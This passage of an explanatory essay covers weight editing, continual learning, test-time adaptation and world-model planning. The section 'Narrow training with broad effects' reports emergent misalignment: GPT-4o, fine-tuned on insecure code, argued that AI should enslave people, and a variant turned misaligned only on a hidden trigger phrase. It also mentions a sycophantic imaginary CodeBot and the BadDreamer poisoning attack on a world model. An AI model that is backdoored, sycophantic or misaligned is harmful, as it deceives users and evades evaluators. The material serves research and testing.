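Similar problems appear when engineers edit a single fact in a model's weights. Suppose Maria leaves Delmas, where all staff work in Lyon, for Nordlys, where all staff work in Oslo, and an engineer edits only her employer. Her birthplace should stay the same, but the answer to "Which city does Maria work in?" should change from Lyon to Oslo. Researchers call this kind of further change a ripple effect. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of ripple effects in 2024.

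A common method, rank-one editing, adds a small correction to a layer's weights W:

W′k = Wk + (v · k)u

Here k is the pattern of activations that represents Maria, and u is the change in output that turns Delmas into Nordlys. The engineers choose v so that v · k is 1 for Maria and close to 0 for unrelated patterns. This keeps the edit from changing other facts, but it also limits the correction. If the network has separately stored that Maria works in Lyon, under a pattern for which v · k is near 0, the edit doesn't change that answer.

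The city can stay wrong even if the network looks it up through the employer. The layers run in order, so if "Nordlys" emerges only in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied "Oslo" have already run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this problem "hopping too late" and reduces it by writing the new fact into several layers. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%. This implies a rise from about 16% to 32%, so roughly two thirds of the answers were still wrong.

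Better editing methods have improved some consequences much more than others. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to facts about well-known people and things, where 1 is perfect:

| Editing method | Same subject under another name | New fact combined with another fact | Logical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| SUIT | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

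The middle column covers cases like Maria's city, so even the best of these methods would change it only about half the time. All three scored zero on a second measure of combining facts. A reversed fact is one kind of logical consequence, so the low scores in the last column suggest that problems like the reversal curse persist after an edit.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports further progress on questions that combine two to four facts. Its method scored 9.4% higher than the strongest alternative on average, and 15.8% higher on questions with four facts. However, someone also has to supply the method with the other changed facts in each chain. An answer also counts as a success if the network assigns it a higher probability than the old one, which is easier than producing the answer.

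### Stating the new fact in the context

The engineer could instead leave the weights alone and write "Maria now works for Nordlys" in the context. The network can then reason in steps: Maria works for Nordlys, Nordlys is in Oslo, so Maria works in Oslo. Because "Nordlys" is in the text, the network can process it from the first layer when it looks up the city, which avoids the problem of identifying the employer too late to complete the lookup. The network can also use the same sentence to answer the reversed question of who works for Nordlys.

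But language models don't always follow the statement in their context when it conflicts with the old fact in their weights. In AutumnBench, systems sometimes wrote down that an observation contradicted a rule and then applied the rule anyway. The scores for SUIT, AlphaEdit and MEMIT only compare weight edits with one another, so they don't measure how much better a written statement would do.

Putting information in the context has also worked less well than fine-tuning when the model had to infer the new fact. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples in GPT-3.5's context and asked it the same questions. It did worse on all five kinds of task than it had after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed to identify the hidden cities. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because they did not let the model reason in writing and used far more examples for fine-tuning. Early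 tests with GPT-4 gave better results in context.

Those fine-tuned networks could also use what they had learned to answer new questions, such as the one about local food, which edited networks often can't do. Thousands of varied examples may connect a fact to the rest of a network's knowledge in a way that a single edit doesn't. That would be another reason to reserve weight changes for lasting facts with plenty of evidence.

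In all these editing experiments, people decided what was false and supplied the replacement. A frozen language model that finds its own mistake can't edit its weights. It can write a note, which it then has to apply whenever the note is relevant, or it can correct an external artefact, such as the delivery firm's map, from which the planner computes the consequences.

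## What happens to reliability when weights are updated in use

If developers let a deployed system update its weights, it can correct a mistake permanently instead of relying on a note. But every weight contributes to many answers, so an update that fixes one answer can make correct ones wrong, and updates make the system more reliable only if they fix more errors than they introduce.

### How one update undoes another

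Suppose a network has a single weight and computes y = w × x. It has learned w = 2, so for x = 1 it correctly gives 2. New data now call for −1 at x = 1. The squared error is (2 − (−1))² = 9, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × 3 = 6. One training step with a step size of 0.25 gives

w = 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.5

The squared error on the new target falls from 9 to 2.25, while the error on the old target rises from 0 to 2.25. Further steps on the new data move w towards −1 and raise the old error towards 9.

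No single weight can fit both targets, because the same input calls for two different outputs. But a network can forget even when a perfect solution exists. Suppose it has a second input c, which is 0 for old cases and 1 for new ones, much as the delivery firm added an input for river crossings:

y = w × x + v × c

The weights w = 2 and v = −3 fit both cases. If training starts from w = 2 and v = 0, one step on the new example lowers both weights by 1.5. The output for the new case is then 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is correct, but the output for the old case has dropped from 2 to 0.5. The new example contained no information showing that only v should change. Catastrophic forgetting is the same effect in a network with millions or billions of weights.

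### Replay, penalties and adapters

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight network, each round of training on one old and one new example closes a quarter of the remaining gap between w and 2, until w returns to 2 and v reaches −3. Chen and colleagues call replay the most direct way to reduce forgetting, but it requires storing old data, which privacy rules may forbid. In preliminary results from *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025), replay performed about as well as full retraining.

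Some factories can't keep their old data. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) reconstruct old examples from the network's weights and mix them with the new ones. They report large gains on public datasets and on data from a precision-machining process at Bosch. The method works because training leaves some of the old data in the weights, and the 2024 version of the paper calls this recovery a "dataset reconstruction attack". A firm that deleted its records for privacy reasons might therefore still hold part of them in its network.

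A penalty discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. For the network with one weight, training could minimise

(w + 1)² + λ(w − 2)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the best weight is 0.5. With λ = 9, it is 1.7, which nearly preserves the old answer but is far from the −1 that the new data require. A penalty works better in the two-weight network, because the old cases never used v. If training penalises only changes to w, v is free to move to −3. This takes little storage, since the system keeps only a record of how important each weight is. In a large network, however, there may be few important differences between the weights that old and new tasks need.

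Adapters, such as the small layers used in low-rank adaptation, are trained while the original weights stay frozen. Here w would stay at 2 and only v would change. Forgetting is close to zero, but adapters accumulate, training on one task helps less with others, and the system has to select the right adapter for each input. That selection can fail when circumstances change but the input stays the same. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns written instructions into settings for computing resources. When prices change, the same instruction needs different settings, but its wording doesn't indicate which adapter to use.

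A system can forget little and still not be useful. In the factory tests in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), one defect detector seemed to improve on old tasks as it learned new ones, but it detected defects barely better than chance. A detector with frozen feature layers forgot nothing on the same images, and a good detector with replay forgot very little.

### Training for a single task

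Test-time training can avoid lasting damage by discarding the update after each task. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Three or four pairs provide little training data, so they hid each pair in turn and trained the network to predict it from the others. They created more exercises by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids, and trained a separate adapter for each puzzle.

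With this method, a language model with 8 billion weights solved 53.0% of the public validation puzzles. Combined with a system that writes programs, it solved 61.9%, about as many as an average person. The training improved accuracy up to sixfold over networks with only ordinary fine-tuning.

Although nobody has tested the adapter for a new puzzle, evaluators can test the whole procedure much as they would a frozen network, because every puzzle starts with the same weights and training recipe. Errors on one puzzle can't affect the next. The drawbacks are that every puzzle takes extra computation and the system retains nothing from the hundreds it has solved.

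*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that keeps its weight updates. Its language model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications, and then trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that leads to better answers. On questions asked without the passage, the model answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone, 47.0% after training on SEAL's own material, and 46.3% after training on material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

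As SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined. It had learned to write material that helped with the current passage, and its reward did not measure how the update affected the others.

### Learning from a stream of data

In industry, a common compromise is to update a network only when its inputs or errors become unusual. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) simulates a production line where a network predicts the quality of arc welds as the welding setup gradually changes. Updates triggered by unfamiliar data eventually performed about as well as constant updates with replay. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a stable network with two small adapters that adjust to each new semiconductor wafer. On two real datasets, this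 combination ranked best on average among methods that included both frozen and continually updated networks.

Updating a model selectively costs less than updating it constantly but may give up part of the benefit. For forecasts of computing demand in *AdaptLSTM* (2026), constant updates reduced the average error by 0.00875, while selective updates reduced it by 0.00473, or 54% as much, at a fifth of the cost. The extra time and energy needed for updates can matter more than the gain in accuracy. In *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension* (2026), networks that followed changes in software repositories were more accurate but took 2.58 times as long to train and used 2.73 times as much energy.

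How much a system gains from updating its weights in use depends on how much the world has changed. *Black-Mamba* (2026) reports that online updates barely affected accuracy on most real forecasting datasets, because the data didn't drift steadily. In a test on news headlines in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a frozen network lost between 2.6 and 36.6 percentage points of accuracy across five of ten changes of year. Across the other five, it lost less than 2 points or improved.

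Retraining on a regular schedule can be enough. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) recommends it, partly because an unexpected update could disrupt production. The retraining sets had only about 100 data points, so frequent retraining took little compute. How often the network was retrained mattered more than which past data it used.

### Long streams without correct answers

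In many applications, nobody supplies the correct answers while a system is in use. Test-time adaptation methods therefore update a network from its inputs alone. One well-known method, Tent, makes the network more certain by reducing the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability the network gives each one. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. If most of the network's guesses are right, the updates strengthen the features behind them. If most are wrong, the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. It can even reach zero entropy by calling every picture a cat.

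Updating weights over a longer stream of inputs can improve accuracy when the disturbance stays the same. In tests with blurred photographs in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026), Tent's average accuracy was 38.1% after 5,000 images and 51.0% after 50,000. But *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports many test conditions in which the accuracy of Tent and several similar methods fell to almost zero.

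Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested methods that update weights in use on very long streams in which one kind of disturbance gradually gave way to another. All but one of the existing methods eventually did worse than a network that had never adapted. The researchers' own method, which simply restored the original weights at regular intervals, matched or beat the others on every benchmark they considered.

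Resetting limits how far errors can build up and returns the system to a version that people have tested. It also discards anything useful the network has learned. This matters little if fog covers a camera for an hour, but the delivery firm's system would have to relearn that the bridge is closed after every reset.

A network that keeps learning can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, although the tasks were no harder. Replay doesn't necessarily solve this, because the difficulty is in learning new tasks, not remembering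 old ones. The researchers preserved plasticity by continually giving a small share of the least-used units new random weights.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides making a network forget how to do things, updates can change how it tends to behave. The imaginary CodeBot became less cautious because users rewarded it for giving in. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that real networks can change in ways that are much less closely related to their training examples.

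"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. It then tested the model on open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, and some argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same set.

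The insecure code alone didn't cause the change, because the same code didn't make the network misaligned when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The network trained without such requests seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user. The researchers also trained a network to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That network was misaligned only when the phrase was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

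A later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), traced such changes to internal features associated with particular characters or personas. It also reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour, so the damage seems easier to repair than to find. All these networks learned from deliberately bad examples. Real user feedback would be more mixed, so the experiments don't establish how often learning in use would have this effect, but they show that testing only the skill being trained is not enough.

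### Testing an update before it takes over

Developers can keep the old version running while they test the new one. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) does this for a digital twin, a simulation that follows a real machine, in this case a 3D printer. When prediction errors suggest that the machine's behaviour has changed, the system collects 300 data points and fine-tunes a copy of its network. It then compares the two versions on another 50 points, and the copy replaces the original only if it passes a statistical test.

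The system then needs another 700 points to learn what normal errors look like for the new version. A full cycle therefore takes 1,050 points, and the drift detector can't give reliable warnings during much of it. The comparison also can't rule out rare faults, because by the earlier 3/n rule a failure rate of 6% is still plausible after 50 results without a failure.

In *Microfitting* (2026), a language model has a separate adapter for each document, and the system also improves its recipe for writing training questions. Before accepting a new recipe, the system trains adapters for the same documents with the old and new recipes, then compares the adapters on questions not used to design either recipe. This helps avoid accepting a recipe that works well only on the questions used to develop it.

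An update can make a system's confidence unreliable even when its answers improve. Operators often act only on answers above a confidence threshold, which they set to reach a target accuracy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that after training on new kinds of cases, accuracy fell short of the target when the threshold was chosen on the training items. When the researchers chose the threshold on labelled cases the new version had not trained on, the share of periods that missed the target dropped by 9.2 percentage points. So even a good update requires fresh labelled data to set the threshold, and this data can be hard to get while the cases are changing.

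### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Most studies of learning in use test one kind of method on one kind of change. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Harrington and colleagues ran eight methods on the same set of tests, mostly with the language model Qwen3-8B.

Two methods change only the text in the context. GEPA rewrites the system's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice. Four methods change all the weights. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and SDFT does the same while keeping the network close to its previous version. In GRPO and SDPO, the network generates several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The last two compress information. Cartridges trains a small memory that a frozen network reads before each prompt, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input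 and then resets them.

Harrington and colleagues measure what later learning does to earlier abilities by backward transfer,

BWT = average over earlier stages k of (R(K, k) − R(k, k))

where R(i, k) is the accuracy on stage k after training on stage i, and K is the last stage. If a system scores 70% on a task just after learning it and 55% at the end, that task contributes −15 points. They also compare accuracy on a stage the system has not reached yet with the original network's accuracy, to see whether earlier learning helps with later tasks.

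| Kind of change | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated new tasks | SDFT | GEPA, ACE |
| Changed facts | GRPO | SDFT |
| Slow and noisy drift | SDFT, Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA, ACE |
| Changes made by the agent itself | ACE and SFT both helped | Other methods not tested |

The network learned three new tasks in sequence, first using tools, then answering financial questions, then answering biology questions, with 500 examples of each. With GEPA, its finance score rose almost 40 points while it learned finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while it learned biology. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above those of the original network. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been of the required format rather than of knowledge.

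Harrington and colleagues measured performance on changed facts, taken from Wikipedia edits made between November 2025 and February 2026, and on a separate set of unchanged facts. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved by an average of 1.6 points on the changed facts without a comparable loss on the unchanged ones.

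Much of this damage came from poor data. Many Wikipedia edits changed only the wording or format of an entry. After the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the original network. The evidence for GRPO is still weak. Each set had only 50 test facts, so its earlier gain of 1.6 points amounted to less than one extra fact.

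The test of gradual drift used company filings from 2015 to 2020, and the network had to predict whether each firm's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on them. GRPO probably got worse because share prices are so noisy that it often received rewards for poor reasoning. But each year had only 50 test filings, so 62% in a single year means 31 correct answers, and coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

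The agents worked in an email application on chains of dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. On three-step chains, ACE raised Qwen-32B's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised Qwen-8B's from zero to 40.0%. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned Qwen-8B reached only 6.7%. Both methods can help, but these results don't show which is better, because the two networks differed in size and only one learned from a stronger agent.

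Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could be different for larger networks or for systems that reason in writing. The broader pattern is more plausible than any single ranking. A method that keeps a network close to its old behaviour helps when new evidence is noisy, but gets in the way when a fact has really changed. Reinforcement learning can replace a belief, but only if its reward is reliable. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning on a robot's own attempts tends to cause less forgetting than training it to imitate examples.

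### When the context is enough

Context may still be able to handle changed facts, despite the poor results of GEPA and ACE. Both methods put general guidance in front of every question. A system with a searchable store could instead retrieve just the fact it needs, but none of the eight methods did that. The delivery firm's bridge closure suits the context because it is temporary and can be described in one sentence. Weight updates make more sense for a skill that takes many examples to convey, or for a lasting pattern that nobody can put into a sentence.

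Context can also hold some kinds of expertise. In *Living Context Graphs* (2026), a language model answers questions about company databases and saves lessons from earlier questions. Many of these lessons are about how the business uses its terms. They improved the model's accuracy without changing its weights. However, the model learned only from questions with known answers, and it could try each one up to ten times. A deployed system would rarely get feedback that good. Most of the improvement in the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues also came from the context.

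Notes can interfere with one another, much as weight updates do. After the database system saved lessons from 146 more questions, the number of earlier questions it answered correctly fell from 269 to 261 out of 353. The loss is small, and people can look for its cause in the notes.

Old notes can also mislead an agent when the software they describe changes. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tested agents on successive versions of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. Agents that started without memories did better on newer versions than on the old one, but agents with ordinary memories from the old version did worse. The SKILL.nb system, which controls when a stored procedure may run, largely avoided this decline. On the newest version, it completed 111 of 180 tasks with old procedures and 110 without them.

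Long contexts cost money every time the system reads them. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) estimates that 398 tasks with Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $39.59 without memory, $200.14 with one shared history of earlier tasks, and $91.31 with that history sorted by type of task. Training a lesson into the weights may therefore be cheaper for a firm that uses it thousands of times a day, but the firm then has to test everything else those weights do.

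## Whether separate models hold up when conditions change

Keeping a world model separate from the planner seems to avoid the side effects of weight updates, because people can correct the model without changing the planner. But a planner may query its model thousands of times before it acts, so small errors in the model can lead to bad decisions.

### Errors that compound

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting 50 steps in a row right. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, or planning only five steps ahead, would raise this to about 95%.

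Real errors are rarely independent. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of world-model safety that one mistake can carry the prediction into states the training data never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. If a model of the city wrongly puts a van on the motorway, its next predictions will be about motorway traffic. Accuracy also varies between states, so a model that is 99% accurate on average may still be wrong nearly every time in a few of them.

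### How planners find optimistic mistakes

Suppose ten routes all take 30 minutes, and the delivery firm's model predicts each time with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 minutes. The planner picks the route with the lowest prediction, which averages about 25.4 minutes. With a hundred such routes, the lowest prediction averages about 22.5 minutes. The more routes the planner compares, the further the lowest prediction tends to fall below the actual 30 minutes.

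This does no harm when the routes are equally good. But suppose the map wrongly lists a gated lane as a shortcut. Drivers rarely tried the lane, so the mistake barely affects the model's average error on past trips. The planner will still send every van it can down that lane. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

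A planner will choose a plan close to the best one available if its model is accurate about every plan it considers. For example, if a route planner's predicted travel times are all within ε minutes of the true times, the route it chooses is at most 2ε minutes slower than the fastest one, because the prediction can be at most ε too low for the chosen route and at most ε too high for the fastest. Training usually minimises the average error on recorded data, which doesn't guarantee this accuracy for every route.

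Engineers train a model to predict well but use it to choose actions, a problem that *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named. A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose a driver wants the faster of two routes, and the ring road takes 20 minutes while the city centre takes 30. A model that predicts 26 minutes for the ring road and 25 for the centre is off by at most 6 minutes, but a driver who relies on it takes the slower route. A model that predicts 40 and 50 is off by 20 minutes on both routes, but the driver takes the faster one.

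The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a small network that predicts images. The network may use its limited capacity to predict the background, which fills most of the picture, and neglect a small moving object that matters for control. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

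One remedy is to train the model for the decisions it will support. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the model and the policy on a single objective. Their method performed about as well as earlier ones, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard. MuZero also takes this approach, with a model that predicts only what its search uses. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such a model can be good enough for a restricted set of policies even if it would fail as a general simulator.

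According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a specialised model is often acceptable for a single fixed task. But when the environment changes, the agent needs accurate predictions about different behaviour, so the paper considers it critical to address the mismatch.

### What MuZero's model could evaluate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how specialised MuZero's model was. They trained 30 agents each to balance a pole and land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted, u, with the real ones, r:

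error = |Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ uₖ|

The error was close to zero for one or two steps of MuZero's own policy. It grew as the sequences got longer, even within the five or ten steps used in training, and as the actions became less likely under that policy. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. An agent will have trouble finding a better policy by planning if its model can't evaluate that policy accurately.

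He and colleagues then had the agents plan with these models. MuZero's search normally favours actions that its trained policy already likes, by choosing the action a with the highest

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the estimated value of the action, π(a) is the probability the trained policy gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all actions, and c sets the weight of the second term. If the search has tried two actions equally often, the second term is 90 times as large for an action with a π of 90% as for one with a π of 1%.

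When He and colleagues gave every action the same π, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some extent, but much less well than search with a perfect model. With the trained policy restored, planning improved on that policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. (To isolate the model's contribution, they had switched off the network that normally estimates the value of positions.)

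MuZero therefore had a separate world model that wasn't general. The trained policy saved time and also kept the search among actions whose outcomes the model could predict. This is an old result about one design in three small environments, and He and colleagues caution against applying it to systems trained differently. It does show that engineers can't assume a model will still work when the best behaviour changes just because it is a separate component.

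### Short horizons, replanning and caution

A planner can limit compounding errors by looking only a few steps ahead. MBPO, a method that Wang and colleagues discuss, trains a policy on short imagined sequences for this reason. But a planner that looks five streets ahead for a van will miss a closed bridge ten streets away. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem for safety, because the action chosen now can affect hazards beyond the planning horizon.

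Replanning means carrying out the first part of a plan, observing the result and planning again from there. Each new plan starts from a real observation, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over. But replanning can't undo a step that has already caused harm, and it can't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

A third remedy subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

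adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Engineers can estimate the uncertainty by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. If the gated lane seems to save 8 minutes but the predictions differ by 6, a λ of 2 gives a penalty of 12 minutes. The apparent gain becomes a loss of 4 minutes, so the planner avoids the lane. Methods such as MOPO use penalties like this when an agent must learn from a fixed set of records.

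The penalty only works if the models disagree where they are wrong. Wang and colleagues cite the paper on COMBO, a method that doesn't use explicit uncertainty estimates. That paper reports settings where such estimates were unreliable enough to reduce performance. Wang and colleagues also point out that if confidence matches accuracy on average, this is weak evidence that it does so for the plans a planner selects, since the planner selects the ones that look best.

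He et al. found some support for caution in the pole task, where predictions were more accurate when the trained policy guided the search. But caution can lead to worse choices after a change. When the bridge closes, the best remaining route may be one that the penalty counts against because drivers rarely used it.

### World models that generate video

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later tested much larger models, using video generators as world models for simulated robots. An agent proposes several plans, the generator produces a video of what the camera would see under each, and another component picks the best plan. In the navigation task, the robot carries out the first part of that plan and then replans.

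The generators helped most when the robot only had to move its camera. It identified up to 64.8% of partly hidden objects, compared with 50.3% without a world model, and reached the place shown in a photograph 46.5% of the time, up from 35.4%. With a robot arm, the best result rose only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. A weaker arm policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, so a world model can also make up for a poor policy.

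Simulating more futures also helped. When one generator produced about eleven per episode instead of three, success at identifying objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. This supports planning with a model, but it doesn't test replanning separately.

Success depended more on whether the generated video followed the commanded movement than on how good it looked, so the generators with the best-looking videos were not always the most useful. This is another example of objective mismatch. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, also calls visual plausibility a weak guide to usefulness in control.

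Zhang and colleagues trained some of the generators further on recordings from other buildings, and these generators improved decisions in buildings they had not been trained on. The gains transferred only to new places of a familiar kind. In unfamiliar settings, the generators sometimes failed to follow the commanded action and instead produced something typical of web video.

*ProWorld* (2026) tests whether a learned model can evaluate policies other than its own. It compares robots' success rates inside a generated world with their real success rates, for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. Before training included failed attempts, the line fitted to the results predicted 18% success in the generated world for a policy that always fails in reality. Adding the failures lowered this to 11%. The sample is small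 and the figures come from the system's own developers, but they suggest that a learned model need not be as narrow as MuZero's. They also show that it is hard to stop a model from overestimating bad policies.

### Programs tested on games

A program that reproduces the rules exactly has no errors to compound. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared ways of planning in one small test world with 12-step episodes. Planning with a verified program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. A simple rule of thumb scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state, planning scored 0.0 and took 86 seconds per episode instead of 0.03. Formatting may explain some of that failure, because the system treated unreadable replies as "nothing changes".

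The broadest results come from Lehrach and colleagues, who tested their simulators of ten games on 10,000 moves from 100 matches that the language model had not seen. All five games without hidden information gave accurate simulators, including backgammon, so dice were no obstacle. In matches against a planner that used the true rules, neither side clearly won. Games with hidden information were harder:

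| Game | Correct next state | Consistent guess of hidden information | Average calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 99% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98% | 94% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 500 |

For these simulators, the system had access to the hidden information in the recorded games. Without that access, the share of its guesses that were consistent fell to 67% in bargaining and 10% in gin rummy. The system still beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at gin rummy, but mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

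*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* comes closer to testing a change in a game's rules after its simulator is built, which Lehrach and colleagues did not do. In a small chess variant, it adds a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive 100 moves. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent planners. A planner using an exact program of the old game won 40.4% of its matches under the new rule, compared with 49.5% for a planner whose model included the rule. The old program was still correct for more than 98% of the states the planner visited.

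Random testing often misses such a rule. If a rule decides 2.5% of random games, the chance that it decides none of 40 games is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. The chance that it decides none of five, the number Lehrach and colleagues recorded, is 88%. The calculation for a 50-step prediction assumes independent errors, so it doesn't fit a program with a missing rule, which fails every time the rule applies and only then.

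The paper reports that GPT-5.4 models failed to infer the missing rule even from additional examples chosen to show it, but usually wrote good programs when the written rules included it. Without any written rules, their programs for this chess variant failed the test in all five attempts. If that is typical, the people who wrote the rules formed the model of the game, and the language model translated it into code. Newer systems may do better, since GPT-6 Astra has worked out games that came without instructions.

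For now, an announced rule change is easy to handle because writing a new program costs cents, but an unannounced one is much harder. Testing programs on competent play as well as random play is a useful precaution. In a game designed to expose wrong guesses about hidden information, a faulty program passed 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the random games with a competently played one exposed the fault.

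### Finding where a model went wrong

When a system with a separate model fails, the model may not be at fault. Wang and colleagues divide the process into six stages and assign a failure to the earliest one where something relevant to safety went wrong. At the delivery firm, the faults could look like this:

| Stage | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The records contain no trips over the other bridge. |
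| State and memory | The closure notice arrived, but the system still has the bridge stored as open. |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that diverted traffic won't slow the other bridge. |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner minimises time and ignores the bridge's weight limit. |
| Action and control | The route is good but reaches the driver after the turning. |
| Feedback and update | The driver took another road, and the log credits the time to the planned one. |

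Gaps in the data and wrong dynamics are mostly faults in forming the model. Stale memory, bad planning and late instructions are faults in using it, and mislabelled logs corrupt the next update. Any of these six faults could cause the same late delivery, so engineers need records of what the system observed, predicted, chose and did to find the cause. Wang and colleagues find that studies of real systems often lack these records.

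Attackers can exploit the same stages. The BadDreamer attack adds a rider to the opening of a training video but not to the continuation, which teaches the model to omit a visible person from its forecasts. Other researchers placed objects near a parked vehicle to mislead a system that predicts the vehicle's motion from laser scans. This changed the planned route, though the tests did not include crashes.

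There is the least evidence about updates. Researchers have measured whether updated world models forget earlier skills, but Wang and colleagues note that a model can keep a skill without its previously safe behaviour remaining safe. They suggest judging an updated model by whether it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed or which plan looks safest. The delivery firm could check this before accepting a corrected map by planning the same trips with the old and new versions. Deleting the bridge should change the routes that crossed it and no others.

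## How far tests on a fixed network predict its behaviour in use

Engineers can check a corrected map trip by trip, but they can't inspect a neural network that way. Freezing the network's weights keeps its test results valid for cases similar to those tested. How well the results predict its behaviour in other cases depends on how it reaches its answers, which engineers can't learn from a test score.

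### Two networks with the same score

Suppose the delivery firm wants to predict which trips will be late. In its records, trips that cross the river at rush hour are late and other trips are on time, with exceptions 5% of the time. The firm has mostly sent its blue vans on the rush-hour crossings, so the van's colour also predicts lateness correctly 95% of the time. One network learns to predict lateness from the route and time, and another from the colour. Both score 95%, and the firm freezes both.

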